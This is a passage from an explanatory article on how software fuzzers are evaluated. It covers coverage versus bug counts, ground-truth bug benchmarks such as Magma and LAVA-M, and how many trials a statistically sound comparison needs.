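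FuzzBench takes each fuzzer's median coverage on each program and combines the results in two ways. For the average score, it expresses each median as a percentage of the best median on that program and averages the percentages. For the average rank, it uses only the order of the fuzzers on each program. In FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024), which covers an unfinished experiment, LibAFL had the best average score (94.75, against 89.38 for AFL++), while AFL++ had the best average rank (2.04, against 2.26). The two rankings can disagree when a fuzzer is usually near the top but does very badly on a few programs, because a large shortfall lowers its score more than its rank. Metzman and colleagues say it is unclear which ranking is better.

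The FuzzBench paper estimates that a sound experiment with ten fuzzers and 20 programs takes about 11 CPU-years and could cost over $2,000 on Google's cloud. Google therefore offered to run experiments for free, and had run more than 150 for outsiders by 2021. OSS-Fuzz switched from AFL to AFL++ because of the results.

It isn't clear whether Google still runs these experiments in 2026. In February, FuzzBench's *Running an experiment* still recommended the free service to most users and explained how maintainers launch experiments that outsiders submit, but its sample experiment dates from January 2025. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked FuzzBench in spring 2025, the latest code change was from 6 February 2025 and 297 issues were open. The software still works without Google's service, and researchers used it on their own servers for a paper published in February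 2026.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so we would expect fuzzers that cover more code to find more bugs. Böhme and colleagues tested this with ten fuzzers on 24 programs, using FuzzBench's default number and length of trials. The experiment took about 13 CPU-years.

They first checked whether each fuzzer found more bugs in each program as it covered more code. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.91. But coverage and bugs found would tend to correlate even if one had little to do with the other, because both are running totals that can't fall during a trial.

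Even with a strong correlation of this kind, coverage and bug counts can rank two fuzzers in opposite orders. Suppose fuzzer A has covered 1,000 branches and found one bug after an hour, and 1,200 branches and three bugs after a day. Over the same period, fuzzer B goes from 900 branches and two bugs to 1,100 branches and four bugs. Each fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, but A has covered more branches than B at both times and found fewer bugs.

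Böhme and colleagues therefore ranked the ten fuzzers on each program twice, by average coverage and by average number of bugs. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. The team also compared pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, and found that the fuzzer with more coverage found fewer bugs on 11% of programs. With a much stricter significance threshold for both measures (p ≤ 0.0001), this fell to 4%, but only 11 of the 45 pairs qualified. When only the difference in coverage had to meet the strict threshold, the figure was 18%, so a fuzzer with a highly significant lead in coverage does not necessarily find more bugs.

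Some disagreement is normal, because the study's two main measures of bug-finding did not match perfectly either. Rankings by number of bugs and by time to the first bug had a correlation of 0.67. That is a fairer standard for coverage than a perfect 1, but coverage still falls short of it. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because agreement barely improved after the first 20 trials when the team ran up to 60 per fuzzer on ten programs.

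The toy parser from the first section shows how a fuzzer can cover a bug without finding it. An input with the compression byte set to 1 and a repeat count of 0 runs the faulty code harmlessly. That code counts as covered, but the bug only appears when the repeat count is above 9. A fuzzer that moves on quickly to new code could therefore cover more code but find fewer bugs than one that keeps trying new values in code it has already reached.

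Fuzzers may also find many of their bugs after coverage has almost stopped growing. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, the fuzzers reached most of the code they would ever cover within the first 15 minutes. In an earlier study by Wei and colleagues, which Böhme's team cites, random testing found more than half of the bugs in the last two-thirds of the run, when coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. So a small difference in coverage late in a trial can accompany a large difference in bugs found.

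The result also depends on the kind of coverage measured. EcoFuzz beat its rivals when its developers compared the number of "paths", as counted by AFL, that each fuzzer found per execution of the target. When Schloegel and colleagues measured branches over time, EcoFuzz covered fewer than AFL and AFLFast on two of three programs and about as many as AFLFast on the third. Its developers replied that they had designed it to find paths with few executions. That is a legitimate aim, but readers could easily take more paths to mean more code covered. Böhme and colleagues advise against comparing fuzzers by path counts because these counts agreed especially poorly with bug counts.

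### Errors in the coverage count

Coverage figures can be wrong. *The Things That Count*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, traces how FuzzBench turns saved inputs into a coverage total and identifies possible errors at every stage. The paper is a registered report, meaning the researchers published their plan before completing the experiments. Their first results are for four fuzzers on three of FuzzBench's 23 programs.

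FuzzBench can credit a fuzzer with a branch that the program never ran. It once reported that a branch in the database program SQLite had run about 18 quintillion times. The error came from Clang, which saves time by counting only some branches and calculating the rest. It counts how often a program checks a condition and how often the condition is true, then subtracts to get the number of times it was false. SQLite can run the same code in several threads at once, and if two threads update a counter at the same moment, one update can get lost. The subtraction then gave −1, which the software stored as an enormous positive number.

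HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, has a different problem. Its test code deliberately makes some memory requests fail, to check that the library handles the failures, and the inputs that have already run determine which request fails next. FuzzBench replays a fuzzer's inputs in order of size instead of the order in which they originally ran, so the failures can occur in different places. When Holl and colleagues restarted the program for every input, the same files gave noticeably different totals.

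They also found that FuzzBench undercounts code written as C++ templates. The compiler turns a template into several versions of a function, one for each type of data, but the standard total doesn't count their branches separately. A fuzzer that covers every version therefore gets no more credit than one that covers only the largest. Under the standard count, LibAFL led on HarfBuzz by 1.4%. When the team counted each version, HarfBuzz had almost 90% more branches and AFL++ took first place, but by only 1.5 branches out of about 21,000, so the two were effectively tied.

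These early results cast doubt on coverage leads of a percent or two, but they give no reason to discard large differences. Holl and colleagues still think FuzzBench is the right approach because its coverage counter is independent of the fuzzers. They plan to test all 23 programs and then check which published rankings had margins small enough for the errors to matter.

### Newly discovered bugs

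Researchers also run their fuzzer on current software and report the new bugs it finds, often citing CVE numbers from the public vulnerability catalogue as support. Of the 150 papers in the 2024 survey, 59 claimed at least one CVE, for a total of 662. Schloegel and colleagues picked 35 of these 59 papers at random and checked what had happened to all 339 CVEs they claimed.

Developers had acknowledged 145 of the bugs (43%) and fixed all but two of those. Another 69 reports (20%) had received no response. The team classed 37 (11%) as invalid, mostly because they duplicated other reports or developers had decided the behaviour was not a bug. The remaining 88 (26%) were still "reserved", meaning the catalogue had assigned a number but published no details.

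The 43% is the share that developers had acknowledged, not the share that were real bugs. It rises to 58% if we leave out the reserved numbers, which nobody outside could check. Some of the ignored reports may describe real faults, since in 14 cases the project was long abandoned or had hardly any users. Developers also tended to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run only briefly and don't face outside attackers. Even if these faults are real, they are weak evidence that a fuzzer finds bugs that matter.

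Developers had fixed a larger share of the bugs in papers with short lists. In 18 of the 35 papers, they had fixed every bug, but those papers listed only 67 CVEs, fewer than four each. The other 17 papers listed 272, about 16 each, and developers had fixed just over a quarter of them. Schloegel and colleagues blame the pressure to show real-world impact, which encourages researchers to request as many CVE numbers as they can.

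The worst case they describe is SoFi, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Its 2021 paper listed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of widely used browsers. The engines' developers rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. SoFi did find confirmed vulnerabilities in other programs.

Even a list of genuine bugs doesn't show that one fuzzer is better than another. The list might be long because the fuzzer is good, because the researchers ran it for months, or because they chose software that nobody had fuzzed before. The FuzzJIT paper, for instance, did not report how long the fuzzer ran, which software versions it tested or how much computing power it used to find its bugs. To show that a fuzzer finds new bugs better than its rivals, researchers would have to run them all on the same versions with the same resources.

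### The case for coverage

Klees and colleagues want researchers to judge fuzzers mainly by bugs and use coverage as a secondary measure. Metzman and colleagues also recommend reporting both, but they put coverage first. They argue that a fuzzer's main job is to produce inputs that reach new program behaviour. Most fuzzers leave error detection to sanitizers, which work the same way whichever fuzzer supplies the input.

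They also argue that bugs are too rare to give a stable score. Even in Magma, whose creators put real past bugs back into newer versions of programs, each program had between 7 and 22 bugs, compared with many thousands of places where a bug could be. Böhme and colleagues chose program versions known to contain unusually many bugs, but their ten fuzzers still found none in 7 of the 24 programs. On those 7 programs, all ten fuzzers would tie by bug count with one that didn't work at all. Where fuzzers find only two or three bugs, one lucky discovery can change the ranking.

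This is a good argument against relying on small bug counts, but it doesn't make coverage a reliable substitute. Researchers can reduce the noise in bug counts by adding trials and programs, but that can't remove the disagreement between coverage and bug counts, because a fuzzer may really be better at reaching code than at triggering the faults in it. Coverage is most useful for showing that a fuzzer gets stuck, or for comparing versions of one fuzzer during development, when bugs would be too scarce to show the effect of a small change.

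Böhme and colleagues also recommend reporting both measures. Two of the three researchers, Szekeres and Metzman, helped to build FuzzBench, whose main measure they found to have a weakness. They suggest running the fuzzers first and identifying the bugs afterwards, because a list of known bugs favours any fuzzer that helped to find them. But this brings back the work of sorting crashes, which in their study meant checking 409 groups by hand.

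## How can a benchmark know which bugs are there?

Böhme's team had to sort crashes by hand because nobody knew in advance which bugs their programs contained. Benchmark builders can avoid this work by preparing targets with a list of bugs and a way to tell which ones an input has hit. Researchers call such independent knowledge ground truth.

The table compares five suites. The RevBugBench figures come from *FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022), and the rest come from *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020).

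| Suite | Programs | Listed bugs | Origin of the bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge | 131 | 590 | People wrote faulty programs for a contest |
| Google Fuzzer Test Suite | 24 | 47 | Old releases of real programs |
| LAVA-M | 4 | 2,265 | A tool inserted artificial bugs |
| RevBugBench | 10 | about 7,900 | A tool removed checks that resemble past fixes |
| Magma | 7 | 118 | People reversed real fixes by hand |

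DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, commissioned the first set for its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between systems that find and repair bugs automatically. These programs have the widest variety of bugs in the table, and each known bug comes with an input that triggers it. But the programs are small and simple, so testing on them shows little about how a fuzzer explores a large program. They also have no built-in way to identify which bug caused a crash.

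Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, the predecessor of FuzzBench, contains real programs with real bugs, but only about two per program, so researchers would have to fuzz many programs to collect enough bugs for a comparison.

### Why LAVA-M lost its standing

LAVA, a tool from 2016, can add hundreds of bugs to a program automatically. It runs the program on a sample input, traces where each byte goes and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then inserts code that compares some of these bytes with a fixed number and corrupts memory if they match. In the toy image parser, such a bug might be triggered when four neighbouring pixels spell "lava". Random mutation is as unlikely to produce those four bytes as the opening characters TOY1.

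LAVA-M consists of four small Unix utilities with bugs of this kind. The program prints a bug's ID when an input triggers it, so the bugs are easy to count. The suite became a popular way to test new fuzzers.

However, the bugs in LAVA-M all have the same form, so the score mainly shows whether a fuzzer has a technique for matching fixed numbers. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, with ten 24-hour trials on each program. On the utility *who*, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs and honggfuzz triggered 750. The other five fuzzers, including AFL, triggered one each. But on most of Magma's real programs, AFL++ and AFL performed about equally well.

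The inserted code also changed the programs. *Who* contains 94% of LAVA-M's bugs, and after they were inserted, only 5.3% of its code was original. The fuzzers spent about 43% of their time on *who* running code that LAVA had added.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested whether fuzzers that find inserted bugs also find real ones. They ran eight fuzzers for a total of 83 CPU-years on 20 programs with inserted bugs. The programs also contained 50 real bugs from the public vulnerability catalogue, and no fuzzer found any of them. In the network tool *tcpdump*, the fuzzers found 59 of the 76 inserted bugs and none of the 28 real ones.

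A likely reason is that LAVA can only insert a bug along a path that its sample input takes, and fuzzers constantly run the code near such paths, while the real bugs were often much further away. The real bugs may also have been harder to find than average, since easier ones would probably have been found and fixed before that release. This would explain part of the gap, but LAVA's bugs still wouldn't be a good substitute for the real bugs that remain.

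Later versions of LAVA insert harder bugs, some of which require three values from the input to satisfy an equation. Bundt and colleagues found that even these were significantly easier to find than real bugs, and recommended that researchers stop using LAVA-M. Three of the five authors had helped create LAVA, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.

### Removing checks automatically

Many real bugs are missing checks, and developers fix them by adding the check. Zhang and colleagues studied 814 catalogued vulnerabilities and found that 170 of the fixes followed one of three simple patterns. In the most common one, the developer adds a condition that stops a function early if a value is invalid.

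Their tool, FixReverter, searches a program for code that matches one of these patterns, whether or not anyone wrote it to fix a bug. If its analysis finds that the program could make a bad memory access without the check, it removes the check. Researchers ran the tool on ten common fuzzing targets to create RevBugBench. If developers tune their fuzzers to these programs, researchers can use the tool to make new benchmark programs.

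The disadvantage is that it's unclear which removals create bugs. Another part of the program may already block the dangerous value, in which case removing the check does no harm. In an experiment with five fuzzers and three 24-hour trials per program, the fuzzers together reached 24% of the altered places and met the removed condition in 8%. Only 219 of the roughly 7,900 removals caused a crash on their own, and nobody knows how many of the others could.

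The fuzzers still differed on those 219 bugs. All five found 91 of them, while 42 were found by only one fuzzer. But the bugs all belong to a few related kinds. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) objects that the three patterns represent only a small fraction of the bugs a program can have.

### How Magma puts a real bug back

Magma's builders put old bugs back into programs by hand. For each bug, they started from a bug report, found the change that had fixed the bug and reversed it in a recent version of the program. They call this forward-porting. Developers have already fixed the other known bugs in the recent version, so most of the bugs in it should be ones the builders put there.

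The builders then worked out what must be true for the fault to occur and wrote it as a condition. Finally, they inserted a canary, a small piece of code that checks the condition just before the faulty code runs.

Suppose a later version of the toy parser also reads a title from the picture file. The program stores the title and the author's name next to each other, with eight bytes for each, in a single 16-byte block of memory. An early release copied titles of any length, and the developers fixed this by rejecting titles longer than eight bytes. With the fix reversed and a canary added, the C code looks like this:

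```c
struct info {
    char title[8];
    char author[8];
};

void read_title(struct info *p, const char *text, size_t len)
{
    /* The fix, now removed:  if (len > 8) return; */
    canary(1, len > 8);
    memcpy(p->title, text, len);
}
```

The canary's first argument is the bug's number and the second is the trigger condition. The last line copies `len` bytes from the file into the space for the title. Three files with titles of different lengths give three different results:

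| Title length | Effect | Reached | Triggered | Detected by AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bytes | The title fits | Yes | No | No |
| 12 bytes | The last 4 bytes overwrite part of the author's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 bytes | The title overwrites the author's name and 4 bytes beyond the block | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fuzzer reaches a bug when it runs the faulty code, and triggers it when the bug's condition is also true. It detects the bug if something reveals the fault, usually a crash or a sanitizer report. AddressSanitizer misses the 12-byte title because it overflows into the author's name, which is valid memory in the same block. It reports the 20-byte title because that one runs past the end of the block.

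Separating these three results shows where a fuzzer falls short. If it reaches many bugs but triggers few, it explores well but doesn't try the right values. If it triggers bugs without detecting them, a better sanitizer might help. A better sanitizer would not help with one of Magma's libpng bugs, which makes two records of a colour table's size differ without breaking any memory rule.

HexHive, the research group behind Magma, says that two undergraduates with no security experience added more than 60 bugs in one semester, at under 1.8 hours per bug. That is little time for adding real bugs that each have their own condition. The figure covers analysing the fix and writing the canary, but not finding an input that proves the bug can still occur.

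### What the first Magma study found

The original suite had 118 bugs in seven targets: libraries for PNG images, TIFF images, XML files and PDF files, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the programming language PHP. Hazimeh and colleagues have since updated it, and the 2025 version has 127 bugs in nine targets.

For the first study, Hazimeh's team ran seven fuzzers on every target, with ten trials of 24 hours and ten of seven days, which took 200,000 CPU hours. In the 24-hour trials, the fuzzers together reached 74 bugs and triggered 43, but no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. All seven consistently found the same 17 easy bugs, while 19 of the triggered bugs took more than 20 hours on average.

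Honggfuzz and MOpt-AFL, a variant of AFL, did significantly better than the other fuzzers on three of the seven targets. Most differences between AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL were not significant. Honggfuzz was the quickest to trigger bugs in the first 24 hours, partly because it ran at least three times as many inputs per second as the AFL-based fuzzers. In the seven-day trials, however, MOpt-AFL did best overall, because after the first day it triggered another 11 bugs that honggfuzz never triggered.

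The study also gives direct evidence that running faulty code is often easier than triggering the bug in it. Only three bugs were triggered as soon as fuzzers reached them. Every fuzzer reached the same OpenSSL bug within ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average.

A bug in libpng shows why the second step can be hard. For one common type of colour image, the program multiplies the width by three, adds one and later divides by the result. If the width is 1,431,655,765, the result is 2³², one more than the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so the stored value wraps round to zero and the program divides by zero. No other width has this effect for that type of image, and the number appears nowhere in the code for a fuzzer to copy. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug. SymCC-AFL was the fastest, probably because it can analyse the calculation and solve for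 the width.

### Leaky oracles

A canary has to evaluate the trigger condition while the target runs, and the fuzzer observes the same run. If the canary leaks information to the fuzzer, bugs will be easier to find in the benchmark than in ordinary software. Hazimeh and colleagues call this the leaky oracle problem.

A bug might occur only when a picture is exactly 200 pixels wide and 50 pixels high. If the canary were an ordinary `if` statement, the program would normally check the height only if the width was right. A picture 200 pixels wide would therefore run new code, and the fuzzer would save it as progress. In the original program, the same picture might run no new code, and the fuzzer would discard it. The canary would make the bug easier to find, because the fuzzer could find the right width first and then search for the right height.

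Magma's canaries avoid this by always evaluating the whole condition, which gives 0 or 1, and adding the result to a counter in memory. The program never branches on the result, so its coverage is the same whether or not the condition is true. Compilers sometimes turn a condition with several parts into hidden branches, so the team wrote short pieces of machine-level code to prevent this on ordinary PC processors.

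This solution hides the condition from coverage feedback, but fuzzers that track how input bytes move through memory could still detect the canary's calculation. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on a copy without canaries and checking whether the fuzzer behaves differently.

RevBugBench uses separate copies of the program from the start. The fuzzer runs a version without the check. Researchers then rerun the crashing inputs on a second version, which records the bugs that each input reaches and triggers.

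*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to firmware, the software built into devices such as door locks and drones. Researchers often have only the compiled firmware, so they can't insert canaries into its source code. They usually fuzz it in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. FirmReBugger leaves the firmware unchanged during fuzzing and later replays the saved inputs in an emulator. At chosen points in the replay, it inspects the processor and memory to see whether a bug's condition is true. The suite has 313 such conditions for 61 pieces of firmware.

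A fuzzer can't exploit a check that is absent while the fuzzer runs. However, a replay covers only the inputs the fuzzer saved. If an input triggers a bug without causing a crash or reaching new code, the fuzzer will probably discard it, so FirmReBugger can't replay it, whereas one of Magma's canaries would have counted the bug.

### Bugs that may be impossible to trigger

When Hazimeh's team published Magma, they had inputs that triggered only 54 of its 118 bugs. The other 64 might have been very hard to trigger, or later changes to the program might have made them impossible to trigger. The best fuzzer found 37 bugs, which is 31% of the full list but 69% of the bugs known to be triggerable, so its true share of the triggerable bugs lies somewhere between.

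Impossible bugs do less harm to a ranking because every fuzzer scores zero on them. They mainly waste effort and reduce the number of bugs that can distinguish two fuzzers.

Riom, Houy and colleagues examined this problem in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks* (2025). They chose 32 of Magma's bugs for which they had an input that triggered the bug in the original faulty program. They then reversed each fix in the version Magma had used, or one close to it, and ran the input again. It triggered the bug in 24 cases. In the newest versions, it did so in 17 cases, and the team revived nine more bugs by undoing other changes as well.

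The eight early failures show that reversing a fix often isn't enough to bring a bug back in its old form, though a different input might have triggered those bugs. The most common obstacle was a later change to how the program checks or processes its input, which can block the dangerous value before it reaches the faulty code. A smaller experiment, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, did much worse, triggering only one of 22 ported bugs. Riom and colleagues had limited their study to bugs with a working input, which may explain some of the difference.

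A canary can also count a harmless input as a triggered bug. Magma's trigger conditions come from the developers' fixes, which often forbid more than necessary. If the toy parser's developers had rejected titles longer than seven bytes to be safe, the canary would count an eight-byte title as a triggered bug even though it fits. HexHive gives this as one reason an input can trigger a Magma bug without causing a crash.

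### Bugs that interfere with each other

Once a program has corrupted its own memory, its later behaviour is unreliable. Hazimeh and colleagues give an example in which a program has room for a text of up to 15 characters, followed by the text's length. The program later divides by the length, which is a separate bug because the text can be empty. If the text has exactly 16 characters, the marker that ends it overwrites the stored length, changing it from 16 to 0. The program then divides by zero although the text was not empty.

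Counting both bugs would credit the fuzzer for trying an empty text, which it never did. Magma therefore stops recording after the first bug an input triggers, and FirmReBugger also counts only the first. But an easy bug near the start of a program can then hide harder ones behind it, because a fuzzer gets credit for a later bug only if it finds an input that avoids the earlier one.

Damaged memory can distort coverage too. Duong and colleagues fuzzed a thermostat's firmware that had one known bug, then fixed the bug and fuzzed the firmware again. More than 35% of the original coverage came from inputs that exploited the bug to jump to code the program could not otherwise reach.

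Interference is likely to be worse when a tool puts hundreds of bugs into one program. Zhang and colleagues reran crashing inputs with different sets of bugs switched on to see which bugs each crash depended on. They found 219 bugs that caused a crash alone and 221 combinations of bugs that caused a crash only together. The faults in such a combination might never occur together in real software. Counting the combinations made little difference to the ranking in this experiment, and AFL++ came first either way.

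Some bugs cannot exist in the same program. Riom and colleagues found that the restored code for two bugs in the programming language Lua conflicted, so a benchmark would have to leave one bug out or keep two versions of Lua.

### Bugs that nobody has listed

Magma's targets are real programs, so they may also contain bugs that nobody has discovered. If a fuzzer finds one, the crash doesn't count towards the fuzzer's score. Magma's builders can diagnose the crash and add the bug to the suite, but that helps only in later comparisons.

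The listed bugs are also a selected group. Someone had to find and report each one, often with a fuzzer, and HexHive says the builders favoured recent reports and those marked critical. Like Böhme's team, Bundt and colleagues warn that known bugs may favour the methods that found them. Hazimeh and colleagues accept that Magma may lean towards bugs that fuzzers can find, but think that adding newly discovered bugs will correct this. Someone would have to diagnose unfamiliar crashes to do so. Until those bugs are added, a fuzzer that finds a kind of bug every earlier tool missed could score no better on Magma than one that doesn't.

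## How many runs and programs does a ranking need?

A comparison of two fuzzers can rank the wrong one first if it uses too few runs or too few programs. Klees and colleagues found that on *nm*, a single run of each fuzzer could have made AFL look better than AFLFast, although the medians of 30 runs put AFLFast far ahead. They also found that AFLFast had no significant advantage on FFmpeg or gif2png, which no number of runs on *nm* could have shown.

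### What a significance test can detect

With three trials per fuzzer, the Mann–Whitney U test can never reach the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test compares each trial of one fuzzer with each trial of the other and counts how many comparisons each fuzzer wins. Suppose two fuzzers are equally good, and we sort their six results from best to worst. One fuzzer's results can occupy three of the six places in 20 equally likely ways. It takes the top three places in one of these and the bottom three in another, so the most lopsided outcome has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1.

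Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches and the other covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but the p-value is still 0.1 because the test uses only the order of the results. A t-test also uses the size of the gap, and would find the difference significant. However, it assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve, and three results per fuzzer are too few to check that.

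The same kind of counting shows how quickly the test improves with more trials. This table assumes that no two results tie.

| Trials per fuzzer | Pairings | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | Impossible | – |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| 10 | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| 20 | 400 | 273 | 68% |
| 30 | 900 | 583 | 65% |

Many studies fall near the top of this table. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues surveyed, 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, 15% applied the Mann–Whitney test to five trials or fewer, and 63% used no statistical test. Nearly three-quarters gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or a shaded band on a coverage plot, so readers could not judge the variation even by eye.

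*Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) gives the usual labels for Â₁₂, the share of wins: 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. By these labels, a comparison with ten trials can show a large effect that is not statistically significant. A p-value above 0.05 may therefore mean that the fuzzers are equally good or that the researchers ran too few trials.

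Â₁₂ doesn't show how large the difference between two fuzzers is, so readers also need the raw numbers. If one fuzzer covers one more branch than the other in every trial, it wins every pairing and Â₁₂ is 1, even though the difference is too small to matter. Only 10% of the surveyed papers reported Â₁₂, and 88% reported no effect size.

### Why identical runs differ

The number of trials a comparison needs depends on how much the results vary. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues tried to find out where this variation comes from. They first changed AFL++ to generate inputs as usual but never pass them to a program, and fixed the random seed, the number that starts the fuzzer's random generator. Any remaining variation had to come from the computer and its operating system.

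In 100 runs of 23 hours each on their own server, the number of executions per run ranged from 536 million to 587 million. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.8%, compared with 3.6% on Google's cloud, where other customers' work can interfere.

The team then fuzzed 20 real programs, and the variation was usually much larger. With ordinary settings, the fastest run on the database SQLite executed the target 20.9 times as often as the slowest. Fixing the random seed and making AFL++ take its saved inputs in order did not reliably reduce the spread. Even then, 100 runs on *jsoncpp*, a JSON library, ranged from 43 to 526 million executions.

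One reason is that AFL and its relatives spend more effort on inputs that run quickly. If a busy processor slows one input by a fraction of a second, the fuzzer may mutate that input less often. It then saves different inputs and mutates those, so the run diverges further from the previous one.

The target can also behave differently on the same input. Zhang and colleagues traced one divergence between runs on *bloaty*, a tool that analyses the size of compiled programs, to a request to the operating system that occasionally failed. The failure did not change the program's output, but it slightly changed the path through its code, so AFL++ kept an input in some runs and discarded it in others. The runs diverged within seconds of starting. AFL++ had rated *bloaty* 100% stable because it calculates that rating only from the inputs it saves.

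Even if fixing the random seed did make runs identical, researchers would still need repeated trials, because the result they got every time might come from an unusually lucky sequence of mutations.

### How many trials are enough?

Zhang and colleagues offer a formula for planning an experiment. It gives the number of trials per fuzzer needed to detect a real difference 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In terms of the share of wins, it comes to

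n ≈ 1.8 / (A − 0.5)²

where A is the long-run share of pairings that the better fuzzer would win. The team estimates A from the expected improvement and the coefficient of variation. If both are 5%, for example, the better fuzzer should win 76% of pairings, and each fuzzer needs about 27 trials. The next table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Improvement in the average | Variation of 2% | Variation of 5% | Variation of 10% |
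|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27 | 145 | 570 |
| 5% | Under 10 | 27 | 95 |
| 10% | Under 10 | 10 | 27 |

Detecting a difference 95% of the time is a demanding standard. Many researchers in other fields accept 80%, which would reduce these trial counts by about 43%, but confirming small improvements would still take many trials. Schloegel and colleagues point out that DARWIN's own developers reported a coverage gain over AFL of only 1.73%. On a program where coverage varies by 5% between runs, detecting a gain of that size 95% of the time would take about 190 trials of each fuzzer, while the reproduction of DARWIN ran ten.

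Coverage varies less than the number of executions, because a fuzzer that runs twice as many inputs doesn't reach twice as much code. Zhang and colleagues measured the variation in coverage using old FuzzBench data, since by 2025 the service no longer reliably produced coverage reports. They used nine experiments from spring 2021 that had run the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. The coefficient of variation was below 10% for most programs and below 1% for some, and it depended more on the program than on the fuzzer.

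The nine experiments produced the same rankings on only one program, libpng, though in principle they should have done so on every program. On another program, the fuzzer that came second in one experiment came ninth in a repeat. On curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May.

Some of these reversals are between fuzzers that were effectively tied. Across all nine experiments, Honggfuzz averaged 17,965 units of coverage on *curl* and AFL++ averaged 17,960. A ranking without ties still has to put one of them first, so a difference in rank does not always mean a real difference in performance. FuzzBench could avoid this by giving the same place to fuzzers that its data cannot distinguish.

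Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many trials would have been needed to tell each pair of fuzzers apart on 20 of the programs. Twenty trials, FuzzBench's default, were enough for 55% of the comparisons. Another 30% needed more than 20 trials, but no more than the combined total from the nine experiments, which was 106 to 154 for each fuzzer on each program. The combined data were insufficient for the remaining 15%. Telling AFL from AFL++ required 7 trials on libpng and 169 on the encryption library Mbed TLS.

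For this reason, the team does not recommend one number of trials for every experiment, but others give rules of thumb. Schloegel and colleagues suggest at least ten trials, Böhme and colleagues suggest at least ten and preferably 20, and Klees and colleagues used 30. These numbers are enough to detect large differences on most programs, but they may miss small differences.

Computing time limits how many runs and programs an evaluation can include. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, testing five fuzzers on 23 targets, with 20 trials of 24 hours each, takes 55,200 CPU hours, or more than six years on a single processor core. With 169 trials, it would take more than 50 years.

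One suggested alternative is to run a small pilot experiment to find the programs that show clear differences between fuzzers, then run the full experiment on those programs. This would save a lot of computing time, but it could also bias the result. If researchers drop every program on which their fuzzer ties with the others, the remaining programs will exaggerate how often fuzzers differ. They might also keep the programs on which their own fuzzer happened to do well in the pilot. It would be safer to choose the programs using only older fuzzers and to report which programs were dropped.

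### Rankings depend on the programs

A significance test indicates only whether the same fuzzer would probably win again under the same conditions. Wolff and colleagues show that the result can reverse under other conditions. On *lcms*, a colour management library, an AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a LibFuzzer run when both started from seeds generated by LibFuzzer. With seeds generated by AFL, its chance fell below 1%. Both differences were large and statistically significant.

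To study such effects, Wolff and colleagues ran four fuzzers on 11 programs, with 24 trials of 24 hours for each combination. Most experiments use the same seeds in every trial, but Wolff's team drew a new random set for each trial from a large collection of saved inputs and gave the same set to all four fuzzers. They could then see how a fuzzer's rank changed as the seeds covered more code, and compare this with the effect of program size.

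Between the smallest program and the largest, AFL++ rose by about one place out of four and LibFuzzer fell by about one. When the seeds already covered more code, AFL's rank improved and LibFuzzer's got worse. The rank of Entropic, a variant of LibFuzzer, didn't change significantly with any of these properties.

A suite of mostly small programs would therefore unintentionally favour LibFuzzer. But with only 11 programs, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of other differences, such as the file format or the age of the code. The effect of starting coverage also varied by program. Higher starting coverage helped AFL++ against Entropic on a library for JPEG images but hurt it on one for capturing network traffic. The averages are a reason to be wary of unbalanced suites, but we can't use them to predict which fuzzer will win on a particular program.

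In *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, Miao, Kummita and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating programs that differ in one respect at a time. They reviewed 25 fuzzing papers to see which program features each new technique was meant to handle, such as deeply nested conditions, long loops or fixed strings that an input must match. Their suite, FeatureBench, has 153 small programs with one bug each. They ran each of 11 fuzzers 20 times on each program and recorded how long each run took to find the bug, up to two hours.

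In one series of programs, an input had to pass through a chain of nested conditions to reach the bug. With 12 levels, Honggfuzz found the bug almost at once and AFL++ needed about 6 seconds. With 16 levels, Honggfuzz took 40 minutes on average, while AFL++ took no more than 15 seconds. Changing only the depth reversed the order of the two fuzzers. RedQueen, a fuzzer designed to get past fixed strings and checksums, handled deep nesting but timed out on most programs that had many branches at each level.

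Results on FeatureBench also suggest that MemLock's use of memory as feedback helps with the kind of bug it was designed for, which looked doubtful earlier because its original evaluation relied on an undisclosed memory limit. MemLock quickly found bugs that needed up to 100,000 loop iterations or recursive calls, while AFL++ and AFLFast timed out at much lower numbers.

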